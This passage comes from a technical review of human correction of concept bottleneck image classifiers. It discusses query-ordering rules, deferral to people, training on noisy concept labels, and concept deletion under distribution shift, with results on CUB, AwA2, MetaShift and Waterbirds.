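where $\hat{y}$ is the current set of label probabilities, $\hat{y}_{j=1}$ is what it would become if the expert said "present", and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. A concept about which the model is unsure gets a low score if neither answer would change the label much. This rule did best on a set of skin photographs, although its advantage over a random order was smaller there. It requires running the label predictor $2k+2$ times for $k$ concepts, or 226 times on CUB, which is still cheap compared with an expert's time.

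Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a fixed total of corrections across a batch of images worked better than giving every image the same number. If a tenth of a hospital's images are noisy, most of the corrections could go to those images, but only if the model's predictions for them are visibly less certain.

More corrections are needed when the data is noisier. Shin and colleagues found that halving the error on synthetic data took 2 corrections at moderate noise and 17 at high noise. But they built the noise into the datasets, so the experiment compares easy and hard problems rather than testing a model on inputs noisier than its training data. In the clearest test under an actual shift, by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, MixCEM's learned order of questions beat a random order on shifted bird photographs, with an oracle giving the answers. There is no known test of the simple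 uncertainty rule on shifted images. The rule might do worse there, because noise pushes many predictions towards 0.5 at once and because the rule puts confident mistakes last.

All these rules assume that the answer will be right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop that assumption. Their model learns from examples of a person's answers when to hand over a concept, or the label itself. The training objective charges 1 for each mistake, by model or person, and a fee $\lambda$ for each question. The ideal policy is therefore to ask when

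$$P(\text{model wrong}) > \lambda + P(\text{person wrong}).$$

If the model has a 30% chance of error and the person has a 20% chance, asking the person is worthwhile at a fee of 0.05 but not at 0.15.

On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues used crowdworkers' recorded uncertainty to simulate a person's answers about concepts. Letting the model defer on concepts gave no higher task accuracy than letting it defer only on the species. Accuracy was close to 100% when the penalty for deferring was near zero, because the model passed almost every photograph to a simulated person who always knew the species. The study didn't test shifted images. A policy learned on clean photographs could defer too rarely on noisy ones, because its estimate of the model's error rate would be too low.

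### Wrong concept labels in training

Human mistakes can also enter through the training data. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Park, Mun and colleagues flipped each recorded concept value in CUB and AwA2 with a fixed probability, trained CBMs on the altered data, and tested them on ordinary images. The table shows task accuracy on CUB in per cent.

| Flipped concept labels | No correction | Every concept corrected |
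|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 53.1 |

Accuracy fell less on AwA2, from 86.5% to 82.3% at the 20% level and to 41.9% at 40%. On CUB, concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4% at the highest level, which again shows that concept accuracy is a poor guide to label accuracy.

Rare concepts help to explain the damage. If a concept appears in 50 of 1,000 photographs and 20% of the labels flip, 40 of the 50 keep the label "present", but 190 of the other 950 gain it, so only about 17% of the "present" labels are correct. Park and colleagues found that a group of about 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the loss. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model got 66% of these concepts' values right, compared with 99% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label all belonged to this group.

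The last column of the table shows that at 40% noise, a model is less accurate even after an oracle corrects every concept than a cleanly trained model with no correction. This is label-side error, because the label predictor has learned the wrong weights. Park and colleagues also deliberately entered wrong values. Models trained on clean labels tolerated a few of these mistakes, but models trained on noisy labels lost accuracy quickly.

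Their remedy has two parts. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights $w$ at which small changes $\varepsilon$ do little harm, by minimising

$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon)$$

instead of the ordinary training loss $L(w)$, where $\rho$ limits the size of the change. The second is to correct the most uncertain concepts first. At the 20% level, the new training raised accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%, and five well-chosen corrections raised it further to 75.2%, slightly above the clean model's uncorrected accuracy. With ordinary training, the same number of well-chosen corrections gave 71.2% and random ones 56.2%, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the right concepts. At the 40% level, the full remedy reached only 12.4% after ten corrections.

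These flips are random, but human labelers tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as confusing "rufous" with "red". The corrections again came from an oracle, so the study doesn't show what happens when the people who correct a model make the same errors as the people who labeled its training data.

### Deleting concepts from the label predictor

A person can also correct the label predictor by deleting a concept that it shouldn't use. This takes one decision instead of one per image, and it addresses errors that remain even when every concept prediction is right. But a label predictor trained with a concept may work badly without it. For example, a linear CBM stopped recognising beds after losing the concept "cat".

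*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* compares a linear label predictor with a non-linear one. Both add up one contribution per concept. The linear model multiplies the concept score by a weight, while the Hoeffding model uses a curve $f_j(c_j)$ derived from an ensemble of decision trees. This curve typically rises or falls steeply around some threshold and is nearly flat elsewhere. In both models, each label depends on about ten concepts.

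The table gives accuracy in per cent on MetaShift before and after deleting the misleading concept. In the first two rows, beds appeared mostly with cats in training and with dogs in the test.

| Test | Linear | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Beds, trained with cats | 78 → 0 | 87 → 82 |
| All five classes, same shift | 90.6 → 76.4 | 91.2 → 91.2 |
| All five classes, average of six shifts | 85.0 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 83.1 |

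The paper concludes that the linear model had relied entirely on the link between cats and beds. That can't be quite right, because before the deletion the model recognised 78% of beds in photographs with dogs. A more likely explanation is that pictures of dogs also get a moderate score for "cat". If that score is 0.4 and the concept's weight for "bed" is 6, the concept adds 2.4 points to "bed" even without a cat in the picture. Deleting the concept removes those points while the other classes keep theirs, so "bed" loses in a picture where it had led by 2 points. Retraining could compensate for the lost points.

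Removing a misleading concept should raise accuracy on the shifted images, but the average fell for both models, although deletion did much less damage to the Hoeffding model. On Waterbirds, deleting the background concepts raised the Hoeffding model's accuracy for landbirds on water from 58.0% to 97.7%, but lowered it for waterbirds on land from 34.9% to 11.7%, and for waterbirds on water from 89.3% to 36.1%, because the model now classified most pictures as landbirds. Retraining on the remaining bird concepts gave a more balanced result, with 68.1% for landbirds on water and 41.3% for waterbirds on land.

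In these experiments, researchers chose the deletions. When the six participants in Enouen and Galhotra's study chose them, accuracy on the worst group improved only after retraining. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier user study in which people's deletions worked better than random ones under a shift, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the model. The number of concepts may explain the difference, since a model with hundreds of concepts can do without a few more easily than a model with ten can.

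### When the expert can't read the concept either

A shift can hide a concept from the expert as well as from the model. The worst response is to enter "absent" for whatever isn't visible. Shin and colleagues tested this common practice on CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, and task error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose wings are out of view still has black wings, so entering "absent" contradicts what the label predictor learned about terns.

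Leaving the prediction alone is safer, but under heavy noise the prediction may be useless. A CBM trained with some concept values hidden, as the concepts-only classifier was, could instead accept "I can't tell" as an answer. The user could also edit the image. For example, Skirzyński and colleagues describe making faint dots on skin easier to see so that the concept predictor detects them. Editing the image might also reduce leakage poisoning because, unlike correcting a concept value, it changes what passes through a bypass.

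When a concept is only hard to see, the value of human correction depends on whether people or models get worse faster. If noise makes a person misjudge wing colour in 20% of photographs and the model in 35%, asking the person still helps on average. If the person's error rate rises to 40% while the model's stays at 35%, asking does harm. Experiments with an oracle can't show where correction becomes harmful, because an oracle makes no mistakes.

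Using a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to correct concepts would cost much less than using a person, but the evidence on whether it could replace one is indirect. In the CIFAR-10 experiments under noise, CLIP in effect supplied the expert's corrections, but it had scored the clean images, not the noisy ones it would see in practice. On the altered bird images in SUB, vision-language models found the new attribute only about half as often as people did. Those models only match images to short texts, and newer ones that can answer detailed questions about an image may do better. A corrector built on the same image network as the CBM would be a poor choice because the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

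No study found so far has asked real people to correct a CBM's concepts on noisy or blurred photographs, scans from a new hospital, birds against misleading backgrounds or adversarial images. None has compared CEMs, ProbCBMs and MixCEM on shifted images using human answers instead of an oracle's. The only partial exception is the work with redesigned playing cards, which remained perfectly legible. A first step would be to repeat the survey of Collins and colleagues with noisy copies of the same photographs, to measure how quickly people's answers get worse. Researchers could then rerun the existing recovery experiments with realistic errors.
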